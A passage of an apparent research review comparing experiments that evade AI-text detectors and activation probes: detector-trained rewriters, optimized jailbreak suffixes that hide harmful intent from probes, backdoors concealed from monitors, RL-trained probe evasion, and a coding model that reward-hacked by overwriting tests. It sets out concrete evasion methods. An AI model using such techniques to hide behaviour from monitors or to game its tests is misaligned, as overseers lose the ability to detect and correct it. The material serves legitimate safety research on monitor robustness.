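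AUROC can understate the damage, since it averages over all thresholds and a school or publisher uses only one. In a test on creative writing, one round of training reduced the AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector, from 0.94 to 0.85, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 89% to 32%. After a second round, the AUROC was 0.71 and the recall was 23%.

Ten thousand queries, enough for 5,000 pairs, had a substantial effect and cost less than $150 for the commercial detectors. The attack would be slower if the detector returned only verdicts, because a pair is useful only if the detector flags one text and passes the other. If the detector flags 90% of the model's texts, independently of one another, 18% of pairs qualify, so collecting 5,000 useful pairs would take about 56,000 queries.

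The evasions spread to some detectors but not to others:

| Detector | AUROC before training | After training against OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 |

RoBERTa-base is a smaller detector of the same kind, and Originality also uses a model similar to RoBERTa. DetectGPT instead rephrases a passage slightly and measures how much less probable it becomes. Its performance did not change, and GPTZero's improved. This is mixed evidence for the conjecture that rewards teach evasions that transfer widely. Evasion transferred to detectors that resembled the target, but training on outcomes alone could also produce evasion that worked on few detectors. One model reduced the AUROC of Winston, another commercial detector,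 from 0.53 to 0.20, while OpenAI's larger detector stayed at 0.83.

Nicks and colleagues suggest that evasion learned against a strong detector transfers better because that detector relies on features that other accurate detectors also use. Most of their open-source results fit this pattern, but there were only six, and the model trained against DetectGPT was an exception.

### Passing gradients through a text detector

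*GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used gradients from a detector to train a small model that rewrites another model's output. The model that generated the text was left unchanged. During training, the detector received an average of token embeddings weighted by the rewriter's probabilities, so that gradients could reach the rewriter. Two further terms in the loss kept the wording and meaning close to the original.

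The rewriter had 139 million parameters and usually evaded detectors more often than four other methods, including a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. None of the four used the target detector's output, so the comparison shows that information about the detector is useful, but not whether gradients are more useful than scores.

A more informative test comes from varying the access while keeping the attack the same. Meng and colleagues trained rewriters against a detector called MPU with its real gradients, with the gradients of a substitute that had learned from the detector's verdicts, and with those of a substitute that had learned from similar data without any queries. This table gives the share of AI-written texts that MPU accepted as human after rewriting:

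| Type of text | Real gradients | Substitute trained on verdicts | Substitute trained without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Answers to questions | 77% | 37% | 30% |
| Research abstracts | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 62% | 57% | 47% |

In each case, the rewritten texts kept about 90% of the original wording by a standard measure of overlap. The real gradients gave no advantage on news and abstracts but doubled the success rate on answers to questions. So for some kinds of text, an attacker without access to the real gradients does distinctly worse with the same amount of rewriting. The substitutes were fairly basic, however, and a better one might narrow the gap.

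The researchers also attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, with substitutes trained on 2,000 verdicts for each type of text. On average, 62% of the texts passed after rewriting, compared with almost none before.

Even two runs of the same attack can find different evasions. When the researchers retrained a detector on 200 news articles from one rewriter, that rewriter's success rate fell to 11%. A second rewriter, trained the same way but with different random choices, still succeeded 71% of the time. Comparing evasions learned through gradients with evasions learned through rewards therefore requires several runs of each, since ordinary variation between runs could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the training method.

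### Comparing the two text-detector attacks

GradEscape used less money and computing power than Nicks and colleagues' preference training. Its 2,000 queries to Sapling cost about $10, and training took less than 50 minutes. The preference training needed several thousand queries and, for the main model, up to a day. GradEscape needed fewer queries partly because each verdict helps train the substitute, from which the attacker can then compute as many gradients as they want. Its rewriter was also about 50 times smaller than Nicks and colleagues' model, so it would take less computing power to train by any method. However, the rewriter has to process every text before use, at about one second each, while the model trained on preferences produces evasive text directly.

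The effects on writing quality are harder to compare. People judged 182 pairs of passages for the model trained against Originality, and 61% of their choices favored the original model. GPT-4 chose text from a different evasive model, one trained against OpenAI's detector, 52% of the time. Optimizing harder against GPTZero, with a weak KL penalty, lowered its AUROC to 0.06 but produced nonsense. Against the commercial detectors, GradEscape lowered an automatic readability score by 0.05 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

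Both studies also report perplexity, but Nicks and colleagues used it to measure how well the trained model predicts human writing, while Meng and colleagues used it to measure how predictable the rewritten text is. In Meng and colleagues' attacks on commercial detectors, perplexity roughly doubled or more. Human writing is usually less predictable than AI writing, so some of this increase may reflect successful imitation rather than worse prose.

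Sapling is the only detector that both groups attacked, and the results look very different. Training on its scores lowered its AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.74, while GradEscape got 45% of answers to questions and 58% of Wikipedia introductions past it. This difference can't be credited to gradients, because the GradEscape rewriter had only the gradients of a substitute, not Sapling's own. The groups also used different texts. Before the attacks, Sapling was weak on the first group's web text but caught nearly all of the second group's texts. The measures differ too, since the share of texts that pass depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't.

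Neither study can settle the dispute about probes. The detectors are separate models that read the finished text, so every evasion works by changing the text. There was also no honest way to pass the detectors, because a language model wrote the text, however human it looked.

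## Experiments that optimize through a probe's gradients

Unlike a text detector, a probe can be evaded without changing the wording. Researchers have used probes' gradients both to optimize the inputs to a fixed model and to train the model's weights.

### Harmful answers with harmless-looking activations

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, added an optimized suffix to harmful requests. They chose the suffix to minimize

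L(behavior) + λ L(obfuscation)

The first loss is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and the second is the probe's score on the model's activations. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model, and the probes were trained to separate harmful from benign text. Some probes read the activations on the last token of the request, and others read them on every token of the answer. All of them combined readings from many layers.

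Ordinary jailbreaks rarely evaded these probes. A logistic regression on the answer caught 95% of successful jailbreaks on average at a 1% false positive rate, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. When the attack's loss included the probe's score, recall often fell from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the attacks still produced harmful answers.

During optimization, the researchers measured the probe's score on prewritten harmful answers. The suffix couldn't change the words of these answers, so it had to change how the model represented them. This supports the critics' point that earlier text can change the model's activations during a later lie.

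### Suffixes found with and without gradients

The strongest attack used a suffix of 16 embeddings rather than text. Each embedding was a list of 4,096 numbers that the optimizer could set to any values. Only someone who runs the model can insert such a suffix, since users can type only real tokens.

Bailey and colleagues also searched for suffixes made of real tokens, using the same two-part loss but no gradients. This search saw only the model's output probabilities and the probe's score. It is their closest comparison between gradient access and outcome selection, but the two attacks differed in several other ways:

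| | Embedding suffix | Token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Gradients through the model and probe | Output probabilities and probe scores |
| What the optimizer could choose | Any numbers | Real tokens only |
| Length | Fixed at 16 | Free to grow or shrink |
| Scope | One suffix for all requests, tested on new ones | A new suffix for each of 20 requests |
| Result | Recall often 0%, with most attacks succeeding | Partial evasion of every probe, with fewer successful attacks |

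The token suffixes did not fully evade the probes that read the answer, and the researchers found no single token suffix that worked across requests. These weaknesses could come from the lack of gradients or from the much smaller set of possible suffixes.

One failed attempt suggests that the choice of suffixes matters a great deal. Bailey and colleagues first tried GCG, which uses gradients to rank replacements for real tokens, but could not get it to evade the probes. The search without gradients later succeeded on the same kind of text after long runs. They suspect that it did better because it could add and delete tokens, whereas GCG only swaps them. The experiment does not show whether searches with and without gradients would find different evasions if both covered the same space.

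### Evasions that carry over to other detectors

In these experiments, optimizing through one probe's gradients often fooled other probes as well, though some participants in the debate over probe rewards expect it to fool only the probe the gradient passes through. Suffixes optimized against a logistic regression also fooled small neural networks trained to detect the same thing. Suffixes optimized against probes on the answer fooled probes on the request, but not the other way around.

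Bailey and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which learn what activations look like on benign text and flag anything unusual. Attacks that evaded an anomaly detector also evaded the probes that read the request, but evading a probe did not help against anomaly detectors. The researchers suggest a geometric reason. A probe divides the space of activations in two, and an attacker can cross to the benign side at a point far from any normal activations. To evade an anomaly detector, the attacker has to reach the region that benign text occupies, and most probes classify that whole region as benign.

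An attack can also evade monitors when its loss includes no probe. The Circuit Breakers defense trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful requests. A suffix optimized only to jailbreak a model with this defense succeeded 95% of the time and also evaded many of the separate monitors. The researchers think the defense contains an implicit detector of harmful activations, so an attack that gets past it may also evade explicit detectors.

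These findings are evidence against the idea that gradient evasions are always narrow. They don't show whether evasions learned through rewards are broader, because none of these experiments included training a model on rewards.

### More than 70 rounds of refitting

A defender can add successful evasions to the probe's training data. Bailey and colleagues did this over repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker optimized a new embedding suffix against the current probe, and the defender then fitted a probe to the activations from this attack and all earlier ones.

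The defender always achieved perfect recall on past attacks, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a suffix that the newest probe missed. The jailbreaks still worked at a high rate against a small neural-network probe and about half the time against a growing collection of linear probes. A plot of the activations showed the attacks moving around within the benign cluster.

The researchers conclude that a model can represent harmful requests in many ways. If harmfulness had a single direction in the model's activations, one good probe would have ended the contest early. They saw no clear sign that the attacker would eventually run out of these representations, but they could not rule it out. The contest covered only probes that read the request, which were the easier kind to evade.

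### What evasion costs the model

A harmful answer is fairly easy for a model to write, so small damage to its abilities may not show in the results. Bailey and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, and four detectors for SQL, a language for querying databases. Two of the detectors used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The suffix had to make the model write SQL without triggering the detectors.

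Almost all of the outputs still contained SQL, but when the researchers ran the code for 210 questions on a real database, it returned correct results less often than before. Accuracy also fell as the detector read more layers, with a strong negative correlation for all four detectors (confidence intervals between −0.57 and −0.92). Recall showed no significant trend for three of the four, so extra layers usually made the attacker's SQL less accurate rather than causing more evasions to fail.

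The researchers also looked for a suffix that would leave the model's outputs unchanged while making its activations differ from normal as much as the activations for two unrelated prompts differ from each other. They didn't find one. Suffixes that changed the activations this much led mostly to incoherent text.

They then used a probe's gradient to make a model easier to monitor. They repeatedly found suffixes that fooled a frozen probe and updated the model's weights until the probe classified those cases correctly. After this training, evasion took far more computation, though the probe was still not robust. Before the training, 256 optimization steps (about 10 minutes) produced a suffix with a 95% jailbreak rate and reduced the probe's recall to zero. Afterward, an attack of 16,384 steps (about 10 hours) still reduced recall to zero, but its jailbreak rate was only 35%.

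Bailey and colleagues (2026) give these limits more prominence in the version published at ICLR. They report the same main figures for harmfulness probes, but in the abstract they call the results "nuanced," add that some probe designs are more robust than others, and call the loss of SQL accuracy an "obfuscation tax." They also drop sparse autoencoders from the abstract's examples of vulnerable defenses.

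### Training weights to hide a backdoor

The suffix experiments kept the model's weights fixed. Bailey and colleagues also let the attacker change the weights, which is closer to a developer's position. The attacker fine-tuned Llama to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and to refuse them otherwise. Such hidden behavior is called a backdoor.

The defender fitted its monitor from scratch after the attack, so the attacker could not train against it and used substitute detectors instead. Each training cycle updated these detectors, then took a gradient step on the model to lower their scores on prompts with the trigger. Other terms in the loss rewarded the backdoor and kept the model's activations and outputs on normal prompts close to those of the original model.

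One substitute probe was not enough, because a probe fitted to slightly different data used a slightly different direction. The attacker trained against 48 linear probes at once, with a penalty that forced them to use different directions. The resulting model evaded the defender's new linear probes, anomaly detectors, and neural-network probes, which the attacker had not trained against.

The concealed backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for one trained without concealment, and harmful answers to normal prompts rose only from 0.64% to 0.96%. One anomaly detector, TED, remained more effective than the others. The attacker did not train against it because it has no gradient, although the researchers expect that a smooth approximation would make this possible. Athalye and colleagues' results on hidden gradients in image defenses support that expectation.

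A probe refitted after training may therefore still miss the behavior. However, the defender's data contained no prompts with the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe fitted to such prompts would have missed the backdoor.

### Training against frozen and refitted probes

Bailey and colleagues studied attackers who wanted harmful behavior. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) examines what happens when a developer trains a model through a probe to remove such behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) covers the same kind of training in more detail and adds experiments on honesty.

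The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after a procedure that removes its ability to refuse, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had a mechanism for refusing. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts. The probe gave each token of the answers a reading z, with positive values indicating harm, and the loss was the average of

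max(0, 1 + z)

The loss is 3 for a probe reading of 2 and zero for a reading of −1 or lower. The researchers backpropagated this loss through the probe into the model, keeping the probe's weights fixed during each update. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

Apart from the KL penalty, the loss has only the pathwise term from the earlier derivation. It has no score-function term to make flagged answers less likely, and the harmful answers received no task reward. The model's behavior could change only because the weights that produce the activations also determine the next token.

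With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Its average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The model had shifted its activations on both harmful and benign text until both were on the benign side of the probe's boundary.

A simple case shows why this shift satisfies the loss. Suppose harmful answers have an average reading of 2 and benign ones −2, with little variation. Lowering every reading by 3 moves the averages to −1 and −5, so the loss is zero. The averages are still 4 apart, and a new probe with its boundary at −3 would separate the answers as well as the old one did. This result follows from Williawa's argument in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* that moving a representation would be easier for gradient descent than rebuilding the circuits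 behind a behavior.

But when the researchers refitted the probe after every update, harmful compliance fell substantially, and they could choose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Continuing to train the old probe worked about as well as fitting a new one from scratch.

Refitting the probe cancels a uniform shift in its readings. If all the readings fall by 3, the boundary also moves down by 3, and the loss returns to its previous value. To keep the loss down, the model has to bring the activations on its own answers closer to those on benign text. It could do this by representing harmful answers differently or by writing different answers, and in these runs the answers themselves changed.

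### Less harm, but few refusals

The loss did not specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers at the selected checkpoints. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others appeared to comply but gave no usable instructions.

Many answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. StrongREJECT gives low scores to nonsense as well as to sensible refusals, so the drop in harmfulness overstates how much the models' behavior improved. The drop still reflects a change in the answers, not just evasion of the probe, because a separate language model judged them.

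Removing the refusal mechanism from standard Llama raised its StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the scores of models trained with refitted probes, which rarely refused, by between −0.03 and 0.07, presumably because their harmlessness did not depend on refusing. These models also resisted some jailbreaks better than before. But the attackers did not include the probe in their loss, so the tests don't measure how well the models would resist attacks like Bailey and colleagues'.

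Training for honesty gave cleaner results. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, against deception probes that they refitted continuously. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16, any of which could flag a token. A set of 16 nonlinear probes reached 0.70, but 100 prompts are too few to show which set is better. The answers remained coherent, and the improvements came from the model challenging false premises or admitting information that the original model concealed.

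### Whether the concept stays readable

Mowshowitz has a rule against training on interpretability tools because he worries that the tools will stop working. To check this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. After training with refitted probes, the best layer's AUROC for harmfulness went from 0.88 to between 0.85 and 0.87 on Mistral, and from 0.89 to between 0.87 and 0.90 on Llama. For dishonesty on Qwen, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or 0.99.

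When one trained Llama model responded to a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, a new probe still scored the word "bomb" highest. The model apparently still represented the dangerous meaning, even though it had changed what it wrote.

In the refitted runs, the direction that separated harmful from benign text turned by up to about 90 degrees, so a developer who kept using the original probe would have been reading a nearly unrelated direction. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also found that retraining the probes after fine-tuning restored their accuracy. Toxicity remained detectable particularly after preference training, in which the probe only labels which of two answers is better, so no gradient passes through it.

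A new linear probe detected harmfulness just as easily after the frozen runs, in which the models kept complying. When retraining restores a probe's accuracy, developers therefore still have to read the outputs to know whether behavior has improved.

The AUROC figures could also hide a large loss of recall at a low false positive rate, as happened in Nicks and colleagues' study. On the MASK prompts, where the honesty gains appeared, linear probes fitted to other examples of deception were weak before training (AUROC 0.73) and no better afterward (0.69 to 0.72). For these prompts, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows only that a weak monitor remained about as weak after training.

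### A network that had to hide a value

The toy network mentioned earlier shows that refitting a probe can fail even with fresh activations every two steps. The network received 32 ordinary features and one additional value, which represented something a developer might want to detect, such as an intention to deceive. It had to compute 32 results that each depended on that value.

The loss combined the error on this task with a penalty for letting a linear probe at the second layer read the value. The network had 12 sequential blocks of 16 neurons each. The first two blocks were too small to finish the task, so the network had to carry the value past the probe to do well.

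A network that used the value in the first two blocks and then erased it could reach an error of about 0.02 at best. The trained network reached about 0.007, so it was still using the value after those blocks. A new logistic regression at the second layer had an AUROC of only 0.62, little better than guessing, but linear probes could read the value again at later layers, almost perfectly toward the end. Changing the activations along the probe's direction at the fourth layer also changed the network's results, which confirms that it used the value there.

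A network can store a value that a linear probe can't detect by mixing it with something else. Suppose the hidden value z is 1 or −1, and the network also has an unrelated number r that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network stores r and z × r. When z is 1, the pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when z is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two cases, and each stored number averages zero for either value of z. Multiplying the two stored numbers recovers z exactly. The builder designed a more elaborate code of this kind for the network's actual task, using one of the ordinary features to disguise the value.

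A nonlinear probe could undo the multiplication, just as the network's later blocks do. Networks trained against probes at several layers did worse than networks trained against a probe at only one of those layers. Similarly, the SQL code got worse when the attacker had to evade detectors at more layers. The network lacked some parts of a real language model, including attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

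### When gradients change behavior

These experiments all followed a probe's gradient, but they differed in whether the probe kept up with the changes and whether the loss also rewarded the thing it detected:

| Experiment | What changed | Probe | Did the loss reward what the probe detects? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding suffixes | Input | Fixed | Yes | Harmful answers continued unflagged |
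| Repeated contest | Input | Refitted each round | Yes | The attacker kept finding new evasions |
| Backdoor | Weights | Refitted each cycle | Yes | The backdoor evaded new probes |
| Toy network | Weights | Refitted every two steps | Yes | The network hid the value and still used it |
| Harmfulness training, frozen probe | Weights | Fixed | No | Activations shifted and harmful answers continued |
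| Harmfulness training, refitted probe | Weights | Refitted each step | No | Harmful answers became less common |

Behavior improved only where the probe was retrained to keep up with the model and nothing in the loss rewarded the bad behavior. With a frozen probe, removing that reward was not enough. The models could have stopped giving harmful answers without increasing the loss, but changing their activations to evade the probe was easier. This limits Nanda's argument that a probe need only be harder to break than good behavior is to learn, because a single frozen linear probe did not meet even that requirement.

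The backdoor and toy network experiments show that refitting the probe is not enough to prevent evasion either. In both, removing the flagged behavior or value would have raised another term of the loss, so hiding it from the probe was the only way to keep every term low.

*training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* similarly proposes, in general terms, that the danger depends on how far a model can disguise a feature without damaging its reasoning, and on how strongly training favors having the feature. The loss of SQL accuracy shows that disguise can harm performance. A harder task or a probe that reads more layers may increase this harm until changing the behavior becomes easier than disguising it.

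The experiments in the table also differ in other ways, so they support this account but don't prove it. None of them tests a refitted probe in a task where misbehavior earns more reward than honest work but honest work still earns some. Developers often face this situation, for example when a coding model can cheat on tests that it could also pass honestly.

The successful runs were also short, at 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers in total, whereas critics of probe training worry about long runs and further capabilities training afterward. The experiments do not show that the evasions depended on gradients through the probe, since the models in *RL-Obfuscation* learned to evade some kinds of probe from reward alone.

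## Experiments that use a probe only as a reward

When a loss is backpropagated through a probe, the optimizer can directly lower the probe's score on a fixed text. In *RL-Obfuscation* (first released in June 2025, later revised), Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner prevented this by using the probe's output only in the reward. They trained three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep giving harmful answers while evading a probe that detects such answers.

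### A reward for undetected harm

Gupta and Jenner first fine-tuned each model so that it no longer refused harmful requests. They then fitted probes to the activations on 300 harmful and 300 normal answers, and kept these probes fixed during training. The reward for each new answer was

−0.8 × (probe penalty) + 1.0 × (quality) + 2.0 × (length)

The probe penalty runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether readings exceed a threshold, not on how far they exceed it. The quality term comes from a StrongREJECT grader, which here grades answers from 1 to 5 by how well they serve the harmful request. The researchers rescaled these grades to between −0.5 and 0.5. Without this term, the models often wrote gibberish. The length term is highest at 200 tokens, and the models often cut their answers to almost nothing when it was left out.

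At these weights, and ignoring the length term, a fully useful harmful answer earns 0.5 if the probe misses it and −0.3 if the probe flags it completely. A refusal, which is useless and not flagged, earns −0.5, less than the harmful answer earns even when flagged. The training prompts were all harmful requests, and nothing in the reward favored good behavior.

The order changes if the probe's weight is larger than the quality weight, because a useless answer then earns more than a flagged harmful one. The researchers tried probe weights up to 3.0 and got the best results when the two terms were about equal in size. At other weights, training sometimes optimized only one of them.

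The models also had trouble starting to learn evasion. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared eight answers to the same prompt, so if the probe flagged all eight equally, the penalty canceled out and had no effect on training. Gupta and Jenner therefore began with a high threshold that was easy to stay under and lowered it every two passes through the data. In a summary of *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta calls the training hard and says that evasion at a 1% false positive rate required this gradual schedule.

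### Which probes the models evaded

The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that each probe missed after training, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers. The average quality grade is in parentheses.

| Probe | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 59% (3.85) | 75% (2.8) | 82% (3.1) |
| Linear, highest token only | 100% (1.0) | 6% (4.78) | 4% (4.96) |
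| Attention | 2% (4.45) | 1% (1.08) | 2% (4.5) |

All three models learned to evade the averaging probes, which had missed at most 4% of harmful answers before training. The attention probes, which use learned weights to combine information across tokens, missed about as few harmful answers as before.

The 100% in the second row is not a successful evasion, because Llama 2 had stopped giving useful harmful answers. Its quality grade was 1.0, the lowest possible. A max-pooled probe uses only the highest reading, so it flags an answer if even one token looks harmful enough. Llama 2 avoided the penalty by giving useless answers, as expected from the reward formula when the probe's weight is the larger one.

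Answer quality also makes two other results harder to interpret. The researchers discount runs graded below 2.5 in one place and below 3 in another, and Llama 3's 75% is not a clear success under the stricter cutoff. Llama 3's run against the attention probe ended with useless answers that the probe still flagged. That run is weak evidence that the probe would catch a model that still wrote useful answers, though the other two models' runs do support that conclusion.

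A more complex probe was no harder to evade if it averaged over tokens. Llama 2 got 89% of its answers past an averaging neural-network probe, with a grade of 4.37. Evasion also depended on the probe's layer. In a separate set of runs on Llama 3 with no gradual schedule, the model evaded a linear probe 90% of the time at layer 4 and 97% of the time at layer 30, but only 26% to 34% of the time at three middle layers. Gupta and Jenner suspect that probes near the input or output respond to particular words more than to harmfulness.

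Averaging is a weakness because a model can dilute the evidence. Suppose a probe flags an answer when more than 60% of its tokens look harmful. It would flag a 200-token answer in which 140 tokens look harmful. If the model replaces 30 of those with HTML tags and punctuation, the share falls from 70% to 55% and the answer passes, even though the harmful content is still there. A max-pooled probe would flag both versions. After training, the models used far more HTML tags, punctuation and numbers.

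Max-pooled probes may also have held up because they gave the optimizer less feedback on partial progress. Each harmless-looking token can reduce an averaging probe's penalty a little, whereas a max-pooled probe's penalty stays the same until the last offending token is gone. Gupta and Jenner acknowledge that an attack may fail because the optimization problem is difficult rather than because the probe is robust. An optimizer with gradients would not face the same difficulty, since the gradient shows how to lower the highest reading even while it remains above the threshold.

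### Separating new text from new activations

To find out how the evasion worked, Gupta and Jenner trained Llama 2 against an averaging linear probe at layer 10 until it evaded the probe completely at a 0.5% false positive rate. They then ran the trained model's harmful answers through both the original model and the trained one, and measured the probe's recall in each case. Together with the recall before training, this gives three figures:

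- recall on the original model's own answers, using the original model's activations
- recall on the trained model's answers, using the original model's activations
- recall on the trained model's answers, using the trained model's activations

Only the text changes between the first and second figures, so any drop is text-level evasion. Any further drop from the second figure to the third is activation-level evasion, because only the weights change. About 70% of the total drop came from the text and 30% from the activations. At that split, a probe that caught 95 of 100 harmful answers before training and none afterward would still catch about 28 of 100 new answers run through the original model.

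The researchers checked this by fitting a new linear probe to the original model's activations on the trained model's answers. They found a similar gap between the two models, so the activation-level part is not explained solely by the first probe's lack of training on text full of HTML tags.

The percentages depend on the threshold and on the order in which the text and weights are changed. Suppose an answer's reading starts 4 points above the threshold, the new wording lowers it by 3, and the new weights lower it by 2. Neither change would be enough alone, but this procedure attributes the evasion entirely to the weights because it changes them last. If either change would have been enough, it attributes the evasion to the text. The percentages also come from one model and one probe, and could differ considerably for others.

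Gupta suggests that the model first finds tokens that slightly lower the probe's reading and also earn a good score from the grader, such as the formatting of a well-organized list. The model uses these tokens more and more, and eventually its internal representation of them changes. If so, the changes in the text led to the changes in the activations. This resembles the earlier one-weight example, in which making a text more or less likely also changed how the model represented it. Telling the model that a linear probe would read its activations, and that its goal was to fool the probe, made no visible difference, so the evasion apparently did not depend on information about the probe.

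### What the split means for the two views

The 30% supports the critics on one point, because activations moved in the direction the probe can't detect without any gradient through the probe. The rotation argument is consistent with this, since it rules out only changes that leave every text's probability the same. But a developer would have been wrong to assume that a reward would not change the activations.

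The 70% figure supports the defenders' claim that models learn different evasions when trained through a probe's gradient than when the probe is used only as a reward. When developers trained models through a frozen harmfulness probe's gradient, the models shifted their activations and kept complying with harmful requests. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, most of the evasion was in the text, where a person or a text classifier could notice it.

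It is less clear whether the activation changes were a side effect of learning to write differently or a response to the penalty. A model trained on the same task without the probe would help answer this. Gupta and Jenner trained such a model on the quality grade, but they used it to compare how many harmful answers various probes caught and do not report a split between text and activation changes for it.

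Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model removes any reward for changing activations. But the split also shows that the probe would still have missed most of these answers because of their wording.

### Activation changes in a longer run

Critics expect activation-level evasion to grow as training continues. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed this pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the tests. They deducted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe on the model in training flagged an answer, with no gradient through the probe. In every set of runs with this penalty, the model first evaded the probe through its text, and its activations shifted later, once cheating was already common.

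The shift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent at a much earlier one. Readings at later layers rose slightly. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from the update instead of penalizing them, the shift did not occur, although some models still cheated through text-level evasion. The activation changes therefore seem to depend on the penalty and not just on learning the task. As in the one-weight example, a bad text loses its penalty once an update happens to lower the probe's reading on it, and later updates can then reinforce the text.

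Wong and colleagues used an attention probe, the kind that resisted evasion in Gupta and Jenner's experiments, but theirs was much weaker from the start. They had trained it on other kinds of deception, and on a test set of programming answers it caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. The model also had more chances to find evasions, since each run included about 102,000 sampled answers, compared with about 40,000 for the model behind the 70/30 split. Attention probes may therefore resist evasion only when they are accurate and the runs are fairly short.

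### How far the evasion spread

Gupta and Jenner trained a model against one averaging linear probe, and it also evaded other kinds of averaging probe, except attention probes. It also evaded probes at layers that the reward did not use, but it did not evade any max-pooled probe.

Adding more linear probes did not help much. On Llama 3, at a 0.5% false positive rate, groups of 16, 64 and 128 probes caught 88% or 89% of harmful answers from the original model but only 38% to 42% from the trained one, and the larger groups did almost no better. The probes in a group still pointed in similar directions, even though their training had penalized this, which limited the variety that extra probes could add.

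The evasive text mostly did not evade probes on a different model. When the researchers ran answers from the two trained Llama models through Qwen, the probes' recall fell noticeably only for Llama 2's answers, and only at early layers. This suggests that a separate model could serve as a held-out detector. However, both Llama models had trained against a fixed threshold, and in a similar run Llama 3 evaded its own probe only 31% of the time, so there may not have been much evasion to transfer.

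The results don't show a clear difference in how widely evasions learned through rewards and through gradients spread to other probes, although some participants in the debate expect those learned through rewards to spread to more. In the reward experiments, the evasion spread among probes that pooled tokens in a similar way. Gradient attacks on one kind of probe also worked on other kinds. Neither set of experiments compared models that evaded the same probe equally well.

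### Fitting a new probe after training

Gupta and Jenner also trained Llama 2 to evade an averaging probe only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. When the trigger was absent, they rewarded answers that the probe flagged. They then fitted a new probe to the trained model's activations, using only prompts without the trigger.

The new probe did slightly better than the original on triggered answers, but it still missed many of them. Its recall on these answers fell as the researchers trained the model against stricter thresholds. Its recall on harmful answers without the trigger mostly stayed above 95%, so a developer who checked only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the new probe worked.

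The new probe improved when triggered answers replaced 5% of its training data, and larger shares helped little more. Defenders against Bailey and colleagues' gradient-trained backdoor also had no triggered examples, which left open how much of the problem was missing data. Missing data was much of the problem for the backdoor learned through rewards, at least. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily collect triggered examples, and a simple anomaly detector that needed no such examples did not catch the evasions reliably.

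### Limits of the stress test

Gupta and Jenner present their work mainly as a stress test of probes, not as a forecast of ordinary training. Their models had to keep producing harmful answers to get a high reward, so the results cannot show how often a model would evade the probe rather than behave well if both were rewarded.

Other features of the setup may have made evasion harder. Probes recognize harmful answers easily, which is one reason Gupta gives for why the training was difficult. The runs were short by industrial standards, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The researchers suggest trying much larger models, many more training steps, and behaviors that are harder to define, such as lying. Gupta's assessment is that "RL really just exploited aggregation quirks here." The experiments show that a reward alone can teach both kinds of evasion, but their percentages are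 not estimates for a frontier model.

### Reducing toxicity with two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz (October 2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with no safety training yet, to be less toxic rather than to hide its toxicity. They asked it to respond to toxic online comments and used probes in two ways. The probes were linear and averaged the layer 20 activations over the whole response.

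In the preference experiment, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The researchers then trained it with DPO, using the response the probe scored lowest as the preferred one and the response it scored highest as the rejected one. No gradient passed through the probe. The probe scored every response before training began, using the original model's activations, so changes in activations during training could not affect the scores, just as with a frozen copy.

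In the supervised experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Here the gradient did pass through the probe, whose weights stayed fixed. The comments were existing text, so training could lower the probe's estimate only by changing the model's activations.

The table compares each method with a version that used no probe. In the preference experiment, that version used a text classifier to choose the pairs.

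| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from a text classifier | 11% | not reported | 0.87 | 0.77 |
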